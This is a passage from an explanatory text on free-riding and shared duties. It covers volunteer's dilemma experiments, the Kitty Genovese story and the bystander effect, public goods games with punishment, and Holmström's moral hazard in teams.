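Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that workers did not want to look lazy or selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they thought others were doing their share. The cause could also run the other way, since workers may first decide whether to volunteer and then assume that other people are much the same. Half the workers gave their estimate before choosing and half afterwards, and the order made little difference, but that doesn't show which caused which. Hillenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have shaped both the beliefs and the choices, and that an experiment would have to change the beliefs directly to find out.

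### What repetition, real work and an employer seem to change

The effect of repeated play depends on whether people keep the same partners. According to *Replication files*, a data archive for a study of three-person groups, people who play the symmetric game together repeatedly end up taking turns, which shares the work equally.

When partners keep changing, groups can't form a habit. Practice may then mainly make people more careful about their own payoffs, and Kopányi-Peuker expected it to reduce excess volunteering. Comparing experiments gives some support for this. In the fitted models, precision measures how closely choices follow payoffs. Relative to the benefit at stake, the precision fitted to Goeree and colleagues' 20 rounds is three to five times as high as the precision needed to match Kopányi-Peuker's one-off choices in groups of about 100. But the two experiments also differed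 in their participants and in the size of the payoffs. Greater care isn't always good for the group. In Babcock and colleagues' experiment, groups succeeded less often with practice.

People doing real work seem to have reasons to volunteer that have little to do with how many colleagues they have. In a further experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some that the ratings from the extra round would be used for research and told others that nobody would use them. Among those who thought the ratings would be used, 73 per cent volunteered in teams of 3 and 64 per cent in teams of 30, a difference that could be chance. Among the others, the rate fell from 72 per cent in teams of 3 to 55 per cent in teams of 30, which is unlikely to be chance. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that having a purpose makes people think less strategically.

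The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Volunteering fell with team size in both conditions, by 9 points in one and 17 in the other, and with about 85 people in each cell, that difference could also easily be due to chance. Giving the work a purpose did not raise volunteering in teams of three. Even when the work was useless, more than half the members of a 30-person team offered to do it, many times the equilibrium rate.

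The effect of being watched by an employer is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied it. The best evidence is the 27 per cent who did a second round for no pay, when nobody on their team stood to gain. They may have liked the task, wanted to help the research, or wanted to please whoever had hired them. Hillenbrand and colleagues had told workers that their choice would affect neither their first-round pay nor their platform rating, so they had no obvious selfish reason to impress an employer, but they may still have wanted to look willing.

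The results are good news for an employer who only needs the job done, because members of a large team volunteer as often as members of a small one, and the large team is far less likely to leave the work undone. But much of the workers' time is wasted. The first round took volunteers 15 minutes on average, so the 150 or so volunteers in a team of 300 spent nearly 40 hours in total on a job that needed 15 minutes. The employer owed the team the same 270 euros in bonuses whether one person did the work or 150 did.

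## Is diffusion of responsibility more than free-riding?

In the games so far, people fail to act mostly because they want to avoid effort. Newspaper reports of a murder prompted psychologists to propose that the presence of others also weakens people's sense of duty.

### The story of the 38 witnesses

Winston Moseley killed Kitty Genovese in Kew Gardens, New York, early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" had watched for more than half an hour while he attacked her three times, and that nobody had phoned the police until she was dead. On this account, the 38 had faced something like the alarm game, since one phone call would have been enough. Commentators blamed moral decay and the coldness of city life, but the psychologists Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, looked at the number of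 witnesses. Each resident could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell what those people were doing.

Much of the newspaper story was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared it with the trial transcripts and other legal documents. There were two attacks, not three. Three trial witnesses had seen Moseley and Genovese together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted and frightened Moseley off, and Genovese then got up and walked round the corner, out of their sight. The second attack was in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see. Residents later claimed that neighbours had called the police after the first attack, and Genovese was still alive when officers arrived. In 2016 the newspaper called its own reporting "flawed", according to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander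 Effect and Altruism*.

This doesn't clear everybody. An assistant district attorney on the case believed that many people, perhaps more than 38, had heard the screams. But at least one witness failed to act because she didn't know anyone needed help, which had nothing to do with the size of the crowd. She looked out, saw two people standing close together, and went back to bed. Manning and colleagues stress that the errors in the story do not invalidate the research it inspired, which has its own evidence.

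### What the seizure experiment measured

Darley and Latané staged an emergency in which people knew others could hear it but could not find out what the others were doing. They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures. Later the same voice began to stammer and choke, begged for help, and cut off after about two minutes.

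Every voice except the student's own was a tape recording. Some students believed that they alone could hear the victim, and others that one or four more people were listening. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the fit, and ended the session after six minutes. These are the results for the women in the main comparison:

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
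|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the fit, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that four others had also heard it.

Each group contained only one real student, so the experiment measured how a belief about other people changes what an individual does. Darley and Latané also calculated how often the victim would have got help if all the listeners had been real and had decided independently, at the rates in the table. Help would have come before the voice cut off 85 per cent of the time with one listener, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. With five listeners, it would have come within six minutes more than 99 per cent of the time.

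However, people who believed more others were listening took longer to get help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. In a real seizure, that delay could itself be a service failure, though a different one from the failure in the newspaper story, where no help came at all.

The students' behaviour didn't look calculated. Many who never reported the fit had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were stuck in indecision and had never chosen to stay put. Students who believed others were listening said this had made no difference to them, so we can't tell from their accounts what kept them in their rooms.

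In one variation, the other listener claimed to have worked in a hospital emergency ward, and the students reported the fit no more slowly, even though they could have left the problem to an expert. This is only weak evidence against free-riding, because just five students took part and they only had to find the experimenter, which a medic could do no more easily than anyone else.

### Four reasons to hold back

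Psychologists call the tendency to help less in company the bystander effect. It has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What holds the person back | When it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Failing to help weighs less on the conscience if others could have helped | Whenever others could help, even if they probably won't |
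| Fear of being judged | Others may think the person foolish for overreacting | When the need is unclear and others will find out |
| Reading others' inaction | Nobody else looks alarmed, so perhaps nothing is wrong | When the need is unclear and people can see each other |
| Free-riding | Somebody else may do it | When the person expects others to help |

The intercom kept students from hearing how the other listeners were reacting, so they could not infer anything from others' inaction, but they could still fear being judged. Darley and Latané believed that students worried about making fools of themselves and ruining the experiment, and 20 of the 65 who answered a questionnaire had wondered whether the fit was a fake.

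Diffusion of responsibility and free-riding are hard to separate because both can become stronger as the number of people who could help grows. But we would expect them to lead to different behavior when people have time to wait. A free-rider may wait and then act if nobody else does, whereas a person who merely feels less obliged to help has no reason to wait. Free-riders should also respond to how willing the others are to help, even when the number of people who could help stays the same.

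### Waiting rather than refusing

In a Copenhagen laboratory experiment with 56 possible helpers and 24 victims, Campos-Mercade used waiting times to separate diffusion of responsibility from free-riding. Each victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped. Helping took 4 of the helper's 24 points. One, two or four people could help, and each chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping. Everybody knew exactly what the victim was losing, and nobody could watch anyone else, so nobody could misjudge how serious the situation was.

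| Possible helpers | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help | Average time until help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% | 3.2 seconds |

The averages count victims who got no help as waiting the full 20 seconds.

People gain nothing by waiting when no one else can help, and in that situation most either helped at once or never did. When others could also help, most of those who had helped at once chose to help later, as in the equilibrium of a volunteer's dilemma where people can wait. If the presence of others had only weakened their sense of duty, some would have refused and the rest would still have helped at once. Campos-Mercade concludes that strategic waiting is the main cause.

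Diffusion of responsibility could still play a part. People who care less about the victim when others are present would also wait longer in a waiting game, because each second of delay bothers them less. A weaker sense of duty could therefore lengthen the waits, but it could not cause them without some hope that another person will help. The share of people who never helped was also ten percentage points higher with four possible helpers than with one, which fits either explanation.

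Some participants chose to help only during the last four seconds, when they would pay 4 points to save the victim at most 4. Concern for the victim cannot explain this. Campos-Mercade suggests that these people didn't want to see themselves as someone who never helps. A late offer protects that self-image, usually without their having to pay, because another person will usually have helped by then.

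Each person waited longer in larger groups, but victims were more likely to get help, contrary to the model with identical players. The main reason is that about 30 per cent of people never helped, whatever the group size. The chance that every possible helper is such a person is therefore about 30 per cent with one possible helper, 9 per cent with two and under 1 per cent with four. The actual shares of victims left without help were 25, 7 and 2 per cent. The presence of others did not cause these people's refusals, since those who refused to help when alone also refused in 87 per cent of their decisions in larger groups. Victims in larger groups also got help sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

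### When a group does worse than one person

If some people would never help, one person alone is sometimes, but not always, more likely than a group to get the job done. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) works out when this is the case. Let γ be the share of people who value the result enough to act if they are alone. A randomly chosen person acting alone then gets the job done with probability γ.

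In a group, the unwilling members never act, and the willing ones know roughly how many of them there are. As long as willing members mix between acting and holding back, the chance that nobody else acts must equal *c*/*b*, as in the ordinary alarm game. They act more often when there are more unwilling people, by just enough to make up for them. The group therefore fails with the familiar probability (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)), and it does worse than one person if

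γ > 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

If so many people are unwilling to act that the willing ones always do, a group fails only when none of its members is willing, so it is much more likely than one person to get the task done.

When the effort of answering an alarm equals a fifth of the benefit, the threshold is 96 per cent for two nurses, 87 per cent for five and about 80 per cent for a very large shift. If 70 per cent of nurses would answer when alone, a shift of any size does better than a single nurse. If 95 per cent would, a pair does slightly better than one nurse, but a shift of five does worse.

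Campos-Mercade tested the reasoning on 378 people in Hamburg. A recipient started with nothing, and one, two or three participants with 10 euros each could pay 3 euros to make sure that the recipient got 5. A second payment added nothing. About 61 per cent paid when nobody else could. Campos-Mercade then put people into pools of six, told them how many in the pool had paid when alone, and formed new groups from each pool. Among those who had paid when alone, these were the shares who paid again:

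| Others who could pay | In pools where most had paid | In pools where few had paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 52% | 69% |
| Two | 40% | 60% |

Both kinds of pool had the same number of possible helpers, so that number cannot explain the gap between the columns. People held back more when they had reason to expect others to pay, as free-riders would.

The right-hand column is harder to explain by free-riding alone. In those pools of six, which include the participant, fewer than two people on average had paid when alone. A partner from such a pool was therefore unlikely to pay, yet the share who paid fell from 85 to 69 per cent with one other possible payer and to 60 per cent with two. A weaker sense of duty may explain part of that drop. Participants may also have expected the others to pay more often than they had when alone, or some may have been barely willing to pay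 in the first place.

In the last part of the experiment, participants chose what to do for every possible make-up of the pool. When only one of the six people in the pool had paid alone, the recipient was 19 percentage points more likely to get the money with two possible payers than with one, and 29 points more likely with three. When all six had paid alone, one possible payer was more reliable than two by 18 points and more reliable than three by 9. The advantage switched from groups to single payers when about five of the six had paid alone. Three people were more reliable than two when all six had paid alone, whereas the model predicts that three fully willing people should fail more often than two.

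Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 studies of helping in emergencies and everyday situations. Help was more likely from one person than from a group in 32 of them and less likely in 48. One person tended to do better where more than about 80 per cent of people help when alone. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Campos-Mercade warns that the pattern could appear without any real effect, because if chance makes lone helpers look unusually willing, it also makes the group look worse by comparison. Darley and Latané's experiment is close to the 80 per cent mark. Before the voice cut off, 85 per cent of lone listeners reported the fit, and hypothetical groups of two and five would have been about as likely to report it.

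### What people expect and what they think is right

*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) looked for the two motives more directly. Each group in the Nottingham experiment had seven people with £10 each and an eighth with nothing. All seven decided whether to give and how much. In one version, the recipient got a gift if anyone offered one, and the computer chose at random among the offers. In the other, the computer picked one of the seven at random and carried out that person's choice, even if it was to give nothing, so nobody could rely on anyone else to give.

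When seven people could rely on each other to give, 33 per cent gave, compared with 44 per cent when only one person could give, a difference that might be due to chance. The recipient had a 94 per cent chance of getting something from the seven and a 44 per cent chance from the one, and could expect £2.55 rather than £1.44. The seven would have been less likely than the one to give the recipient anything only if the rate of giving had fallen from 44 per cent to below 8.

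The design also allowed for an unselfish reason to hold back. A person willing to give only £1 might offer nothing, so that the computer would choose a larger gift from somebody else. If many people had done this, the average gift among those who gave should have been higher when people could rely on each other. It was lower, at £2.71 compared with £3.23 when they could not, so there is no sign that people held back for this reason.

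People who gave nothing expected fewer of the others to give than the givers did. If they had been free-riding, they would have expected more. Hillenbrand and colleagues' online workers showed a similar pattern, and in both cases people may have assumed that others were like themselves. To look for a weaker sense of duty, Fromell and colleagues asked 122 other people to rate how socially appropriate each possible gift was. Giving nothing got the lowest rating in both versions, and none of the ratings differed significantly between the versions.

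The experiment gave little support to either explanation, but its tests were limited. Giving fell only slightly, so there was little to explain. Ratings of what is proper are an indirect measure of how guilty people would feel. Both versions had seven possible givers, so the experiment could not detect any effect of simply having other possible givers.

### Do crowds leave victims without help?

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of that size would lower the share to about 35 per cent. At least one of two such people would still help 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one person alone.

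The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when helping meant physical risk. If people were simply free-riding, we would expect the opposite, because greater risk gives them more reason to leave the job to others. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger makes it clear the emergency is real, and that other bystanders can provide physical support. The second explanation is similar to the lift that needs two people, where a colleague's help makes one's own effort worthwhile.

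The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Experiments with such actors may therefore exaggerate how unhelpful real crowds are, partly because the actors' calm suggests that nothing is wrong.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, by calming somebody down, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, or comforting or helping a victim. The rate did not differ significantly between the three countries. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10 per cent higher odds that somebody would intervene.

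These conflicts had an average of 16 bystanders, of whom nearly four intervened. Roughly three-quarters of bystanders did nothing, even though the victim almost always got some help. Earlier studies had found that bystanders intervened in a much smaller share of conflicts. The figures were 11 and 74 per cent of assaults in two studies that used police files, and between 26 and 40 per cent in studies that used observers in bars. Philpot and colleagues think that files and observers miss much of what happens in a fight.

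The footage is also limited to incidents that camera operators noticed in city-centre business and entertainment districts. The researchers counted everybody except the two people in conflict as a bystander, so some of those who stepped in were probably friends of theirs. Larger crowds may not have caused more people to help, since a more alarming fight may attract both more onlookers and more helpers. Some attempts to intervene may also have failed. The study is good evidence against the belief that city crowds usually stand by, but it doesn't show whether a given victim would have done better with fewer people around.

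### Blame that falls on everybody

Some logicians use "diffusion of responsibility" for a fact about blame after the event, regardless of what anyone felt at the time. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) build on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formulation of an old principle, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They count someone as responsible for an outcome if that person had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if two or more people are responsible for the same outcome in this sense. Suppose the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure, and each can blame the other. Naumov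 and Tao raise a similar worry about collisions between two self-driving cars.

In the extreme case of an unanswered alarm, anyone on the shift could have made sure that somebody answered it, so all of them are responsible, whether there are five or a hundred. The definition does not divide the blame among them, which is what Darley and Latané supposed people do in their own minds. Oddly, under the same definition, Ann gets no credit if she answers while her colleagues sit still. She isn't responsible for the alarm being answered, because she could not have guaranteed that nobody else would answer it.

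The lift that needs two people gives the opposite result. If nobody comes, no single person could have ensured the lift, so nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this a responsibility gap. In their example, a death-row prisoner can get clemency only if a state board and the governor both support it. If both refuse at the same time, neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

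Jiang and Naumov show that people cannot avoid diffused blame by acting one after another, even if each knows what the others have done. Anyone who could have prevented the outcome when all chose at once can still prevent it when they choose in order. But choosing in order does ensure that someone answers the alarm if people follow their incentives, because the last person to choose, seeing that nobody has gone, gets 8 by going and nothing by staying. If the alarm did go unanswered, everybody would still share the blame.

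Naumov and Tao prove that when people act in order and know all earlier moves, a procedure can avoid diffusion only if, however events unfold, one person at some point has the power to choose alone any possible outcome. They call this an elected dictatorship. With two people, one of them must have that power from the start. The theorem does not cover simultaneous choices, such as a secret ballot, where a majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator.

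If two nurses on a ward can both answer an alarm and neither does, they share the blame. To make one nurse solely responsible in this sense, the ward would have to prevent the others from answering, and then nobody could step in if that nurse didn't come.

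## What happens when everyone can contribute a part?

Answering an alarm takes one person and lifting a patient takes two, and any further help is wasted. In other shared jobs, every contribution helps. When colleagues write a manual for a machine they all use, for example, each hour anyone spends on it makes it a little better. Free-riding then usually results in a thinner manual rather than no manual, and whether that is a service failure depends on how much is missing.

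### The token game

Economists study jobs of this kind with the linear public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran a standard version in Zurich. Four people each get 20 tokens. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, how many to keep and how many to give to a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four, including anyone who gave nothing. A player's payoff is therefore

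20 − own gift + 0.4 × (total gifts of all four).

| | The other three give nothing | The other three give everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Give all 20** | 8 | 32 |
| **Give nothing** | 20 | 44 |

Someone who gives a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, although the four together get 1.6 from it. The loss is the same whatever the others do, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy, as leaving the mess was in the shared workshop.

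Repeating the game doesn't change the prediction for selfish players who all know when it ends. Nobody gives in the last round, so a gift in the round before can't earn anything in return, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When an extra hour becomes less useful

A constant return is a simplification, since the first ten hours on a manual usually help more than the next ten. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who divide what they have between private consumption and a public good, and want some of each.

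Suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 spare hours, and each one's payoff is the hours they keep free multiplied by the total hours spent on the manual. If Ben does nothing, Ann does best to work 6 hours. For every hour Ben works, she cuts her own work by half an hour, and he responds to her in the same way. In equilibrium each works 4 hours and gets 64. If both worked 6 hours, each would get 72. The table shows how the equilibrium changes with their circumstances:

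| Situation | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Total, including outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 12 spare hours | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ann has 14 and Ben 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ann has 18 and Ben 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both have 12, but Ann wants the manual more and would work 8 hours if alone | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Both have 12, and an outsider adds 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The outsider's 3 hours come equally out of Ann's and Ben's spare time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

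The person with more time, or a stronger wish for the manual, does most of the work. Moving two spare hours from Ben to Ann changes who does the work but not how much gets done, and both still have 8 free hours. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of this result that doesn't assume a particular formula for people's tastes. It requires that the transfer only involves people who already contribute, and that they all keep contributing. In the third row, Ben loses more hours than he was putting in, so he stops contributing and the total changes.

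Outside help partly replaces the work of insiders. The outsider's 3 hours raise the total by only 1 hour, because Ann and Ben each cut back by an hour. If the helper's time comes out of Ann and Ben's own, as with a service paid for by a tax, they together cut back by the full 3 hours and the total stays at 8.

Extra colleagues add little to the total. With 12 spare hours each, two people put in 8 hours between them, five put in 10 and a hundred put in 11.9. If they could agree on the best amount, they would work 6 hours each, or 600 hours for a hundred people. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that when people differ in wealth or tastes, the share who contribute also shrinks towards zero as the group grows. He concluded that the model doesn't fit even the broadest facts about charity, and that a realistic one needs other motives for giving.

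If one person does all the work, everyone else can benefit by taking over some of that person's other duties. Suppose Ann has 18 spare hours and each of her ten colleagues has 6. Ann spends 9 hours on the manual and her colleagues spend none. If each colleague takes over 36 minutes of her other duties, she has 24 spare hours and spends 12 of them on the manual. Each colleague's payoff rises from 54 to 64.8, and Ann's rises from 81 to 144.

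Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested how far people cut their voluntary giving when they are forced to contribute. Players in groups of three had seven tokens each and a table of payoffs. The gift that earned a player the most fell as the others gave more, from six tokens if they gave none to three if they gave six between them and none if they gave twelve. The equilibrium was for each player to give three tokens, although all three would have earned the most if each had given six. In some groups, Andreoni made the first two tokens compulsory. Selfish players would have cut their voluntary gifts from three tokens to one, leaving the total unchanged. On average, players offset only 71.5 per cent of the compulsory gift, though this rose to 84 per cent in the last round with each set of partners.

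Andreoni took the remainder as evidence that people get something from giving itself that a compulsory gift can't replace. The studies of real charities he cites found much less offsetting, estimated at 5 to 28 per cent of government grants, but they could not separate the effect of people's motives from the effect of how charities and grants work.

### Why giving starts high and runs down

In the ordinary token game, people start by giving far more than selfish players would. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments, in which players gave 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in the first rounds. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

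One explanation is that players learn that giving loses money. If so, giving should fall at about the same speed however long the game lasts. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, found that it fell more slowly in longer games. In their 40-round games with groups of ten, giving fell from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent, while in a 60-round game it fell from 51 to 19.2 per cent. The players in the 60-round game had already played several times, so they are unlikely to have needed the extra rounds to learn that giving loses money.

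Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, looked for the cause in how people respond to each other. They asked 140 students in Zurich how many tokens they would give for each possible average gift by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw then decided whose answers would count for real money, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. The answers fell into these types:

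- **Conditional cooperators (55 per cent)** gave more when the others gave more.
- **Free riders (23 per cent)** gave nothing, whatever the others did.
- **Triangle contributors (12 per cent)** raised their gift with the others' gifts up to a point and then lowered it.
- **The remaining 10 per cent** fitted none of these patterns.

The same students also played ten rounds with new partners each time. Gifts began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round, mainly because most conditional cooperators only partly matched what others gave. On average, students said they would give about 1 token plus 0.43 for every token that others gave. If everybody followed that rule and expected others to repeat their last gift, an average gift of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7.

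Real gifts fell more slowly because people moved their expectations less than halfway towards what they had just seen others give, and because in the early rounds they gave more than their own answers implied, perhaps to encourage others. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who gave exactly what they expected others to give, giving stayed at 8 tokens, even though these players revised their expectations as the real ones had.

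Contributions can therefore decline without a few determined free riders, as they do in simulations where everyone partially matches others' contributions to the same degree. Like the online workers who volunteered more when they expected a teammate to volunteer, these students were not simply trying to live off others. Many wanted to do their share but set it slightly below everyone else's, which was enough to make the group's contributions fall.

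### Does a larger group give less?

Olson argued that each member's reward for contributing shrinks as the group grows. In the token game, experimenters can change the number of players without changing that reward. Isaac and colleagues did this in 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each token given returned 0.75 to every member, group size made no discernible difference to the share of tokens people gave. When it returned 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share than groups of 4 and 10.

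Giving declined in groups of 40 when each member's return per token was only 0.03, much as it did in small groups with a return of 0.30. Isaac and colleagues compared the cases by calculating how much the other members would have to give, on average, for someone who gave one token to be as well off as if nobody had given. With a return of 0.30, the giver loses 0.70 and needs the others to give 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 tokens to recover it. That is 0.78 each from three people, but only 0.02 each from 99.

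| People | Return to each member | Value of one token to the whole group | Average gift from others that repays a giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.83 |

A token is worth the same to the group in the first and last rows, but ten times as many people share it in the last row. When a large group shares a fixed benefit, its members have about as much trouble cooperating as members of a small group with a low return. When every member gets the full return however many others do too, a larger group has more to gain from cooperating and needs less from each member. An hour spent writing a manual is closer to this second case, because one reader doesn't use up the page for the next, while a bonus pool split among a team is closer to the first.

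Most of these students played for up to three points of course credit, with rounds lasting several days, and anyone who missed a round automatically gave nothing. In groups of 100, between 35 and 45 per cent of players missed each of the later rounds, so those who took part must have given about half their tokens or more. In three further experiments, groups of 40 played for cash in a single session and gave even more. The break-even figures don't explain everything, because people in groups of 40 and 100 gave no more at a return of 0.75 than at 0.30.

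Later results are broadly similar. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, a review by Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), describes an experiment with 1,110 people in which groups of up to 100 gave more as their size increased. It also cites an experiment in which groups of eight gave more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high.

Their own experiment seems at first to contradict this, since cooperation fell from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. The 142 participants played games of uncertain length, averaging a minute, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each player earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, whatever the group size. In the simplest version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6.

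Under these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 4 and gives the others 8 in total. In a pair the partner gets all 8, but in a group of nine each of the other eight gets only 1. The experiment therefore resembles the case where a fixed benefit is divided among more people, in which Isaac and colleagues would also expect large groups to do badly.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the fall to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the others will do. They kept the temptation to defect from a cooperating group the same at every size, so it can't account for the difference. But if each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating at the start, the chance that they all do is 90 per cent in a pair and only 43 per cent in a group of nine. Over 21 games, pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more, but larger groups did not.

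Cooperation fell sharply when Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level between full cooperation and defection. The results suggest that players answered each other's partial cuts with further cuts, rather than using small steps to build up trust, as the researchers had thought they might.

### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the token game. After seeing everyone's gifts, players could pay to punish each other. Each punishment point took 10 per cent off the target's payoff for the round. The first two points against a person cost the punisher 1 token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

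Suppose three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. The three then have 24 each, and the free rider has 44. If each of the three assigns one punishment point, the free rider drops to 30.8, just below the 32 that the free rider would have earned by giving. If only two do so, the free rider keeps 35.2 and has no reason to change. People can therefore free-ride on punishment too, and selfish players would leave it to others or not punish at all.

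It also uses up tokens. In this example the group's total for the round falls from 116 to 99.8. If the free rider gives everything from then on, the group earns 128 a round, 12 more than before, so it recovers the loss in two rounds.

Fehr and Gächter's 112 players punished free riders anyway, and did so more heavily the further the free riders' contributions fell below the others'. When players met new partners every round, so that punishers were unlikely to benefit if a free rider began giving more, they still gave 58 per cent of their tokens on average, two to four times as much as without punishment. Across the different versions of the experiment, average giving with punishment stayed between 50 and 95 per cent instead of declining.

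More giving doesn't always leave a group better off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, compared games with and without punishment across 360 conditions, with 7,100 online participants. Punishment raised giving from 73 to 80 per cent of tokens. But after the costs of punishment were subtracted, groups achieved 63 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 71 per cent without punishment. In a second set of games, run to check the first, groups achieved 68 per cent with punishment and 72 per cent without, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

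Results varied widely around that average. In the second set, punishment cut the gain by 44 per cent in one setting and raised it by 29 per cent in another. Whether players could talk in a chat window was more than three times as important as any other feature for predicting the outcome. Talking may help a group agree on a fair share and on who deserves punishment, though the experiment did not test that explanation. Longer games helped only when players could talk. The cost of punishment and the size of the penalty, which earlier researchers had studied most, made almost no difference.

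Some of these games also began with everyone's tokens already in the common project, so players had to withdraw them to keep them. That default made punishment work better when players could withdraw some of their tokens, and worse when they had to withdraw all or none. Differences like these probably explain why people gave 73 per cent even without punishment, well above the usual starting level in the older experiments.

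People find it hard to predict which settings will suit punishment. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of the second set, given a description of each game and its outcome without punishment. On average, both groups did about as well as someone who always guessed the mean from the first set. A statistical model fitted to the first set explained about half of the variation, and none of the 553 people beat it.

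## Why does a team paid on its joint output work too little?

In the token game, the experimenters fixed what each gift earned, but business partners decide for themselves how to divide what they earn together. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that under any division at least one partner gains by slacking, if the partners see only the team's total output and share out exactly that amount. Economists call this last condition budget balance.

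In an older definition by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, quoted in the review *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), the members of a team have only common interests, so they would never free-ride. Holmström used "team" more loosely, for people whose work is connected, and assumed that each of them dislikes effort and likes money.

### Ten partners who produce as much as one

Suppose that each unit of effort adds 1 to a firm's income, and that a partner who puts in effort *e* bears a burden equivalent to losing *e*²/2 of income, so each extra bit of work is more tiring than the last. The partners as a group do best if each works until the burden of the next bit of effort equals the income it adds, which happens at *e* = 1. But if *n* partners share the income equally, each receives only 1/*n* of what their own effort adds, so each stops at *e* = 1/*n*, whatever the others do.

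The firm's income is then *n* × 1/*n* = 1, and the partners' effort costs them 1/(2*n*) in total. Their surplus, meaning income minus the cost of effort, is (2*n* − 1)/(2*n*). If they all worked 1 it would be *n*/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible surplus that they achieve:

(2n − 1)/n².

| Partners | Each works | Firm's income | Surplus | Best possible surplus | Share achieved |
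|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

Ten partners produce no more than one person working alone. As a group they are still better off than that person, because the work is less tiring when ten people share it. Their clients get a tenth of the work that the firm could profitably do.

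Unequal shares don't raise the firm's income. A partner with a 70 per cent share works 0.7 and one with a 30 per cent share works 0.3, so the income is still 1.

### Why no other division works

The partners could replace fixed shares with more elaborate rules, such as bonuses at certain levels of income or fines that one partner pays to another. But when pay changes smoothly with output, a partner will put in the best amount of effort only if their pay rises by a full pound for every extra pound the team earns. With ten partners, the firm would have to pay out ten pounds for each extra pound it took in.

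In the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) calls this a fake proof because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, when pay might jump at some level. The full proof starts from the fact that nobody can tell who slacked.

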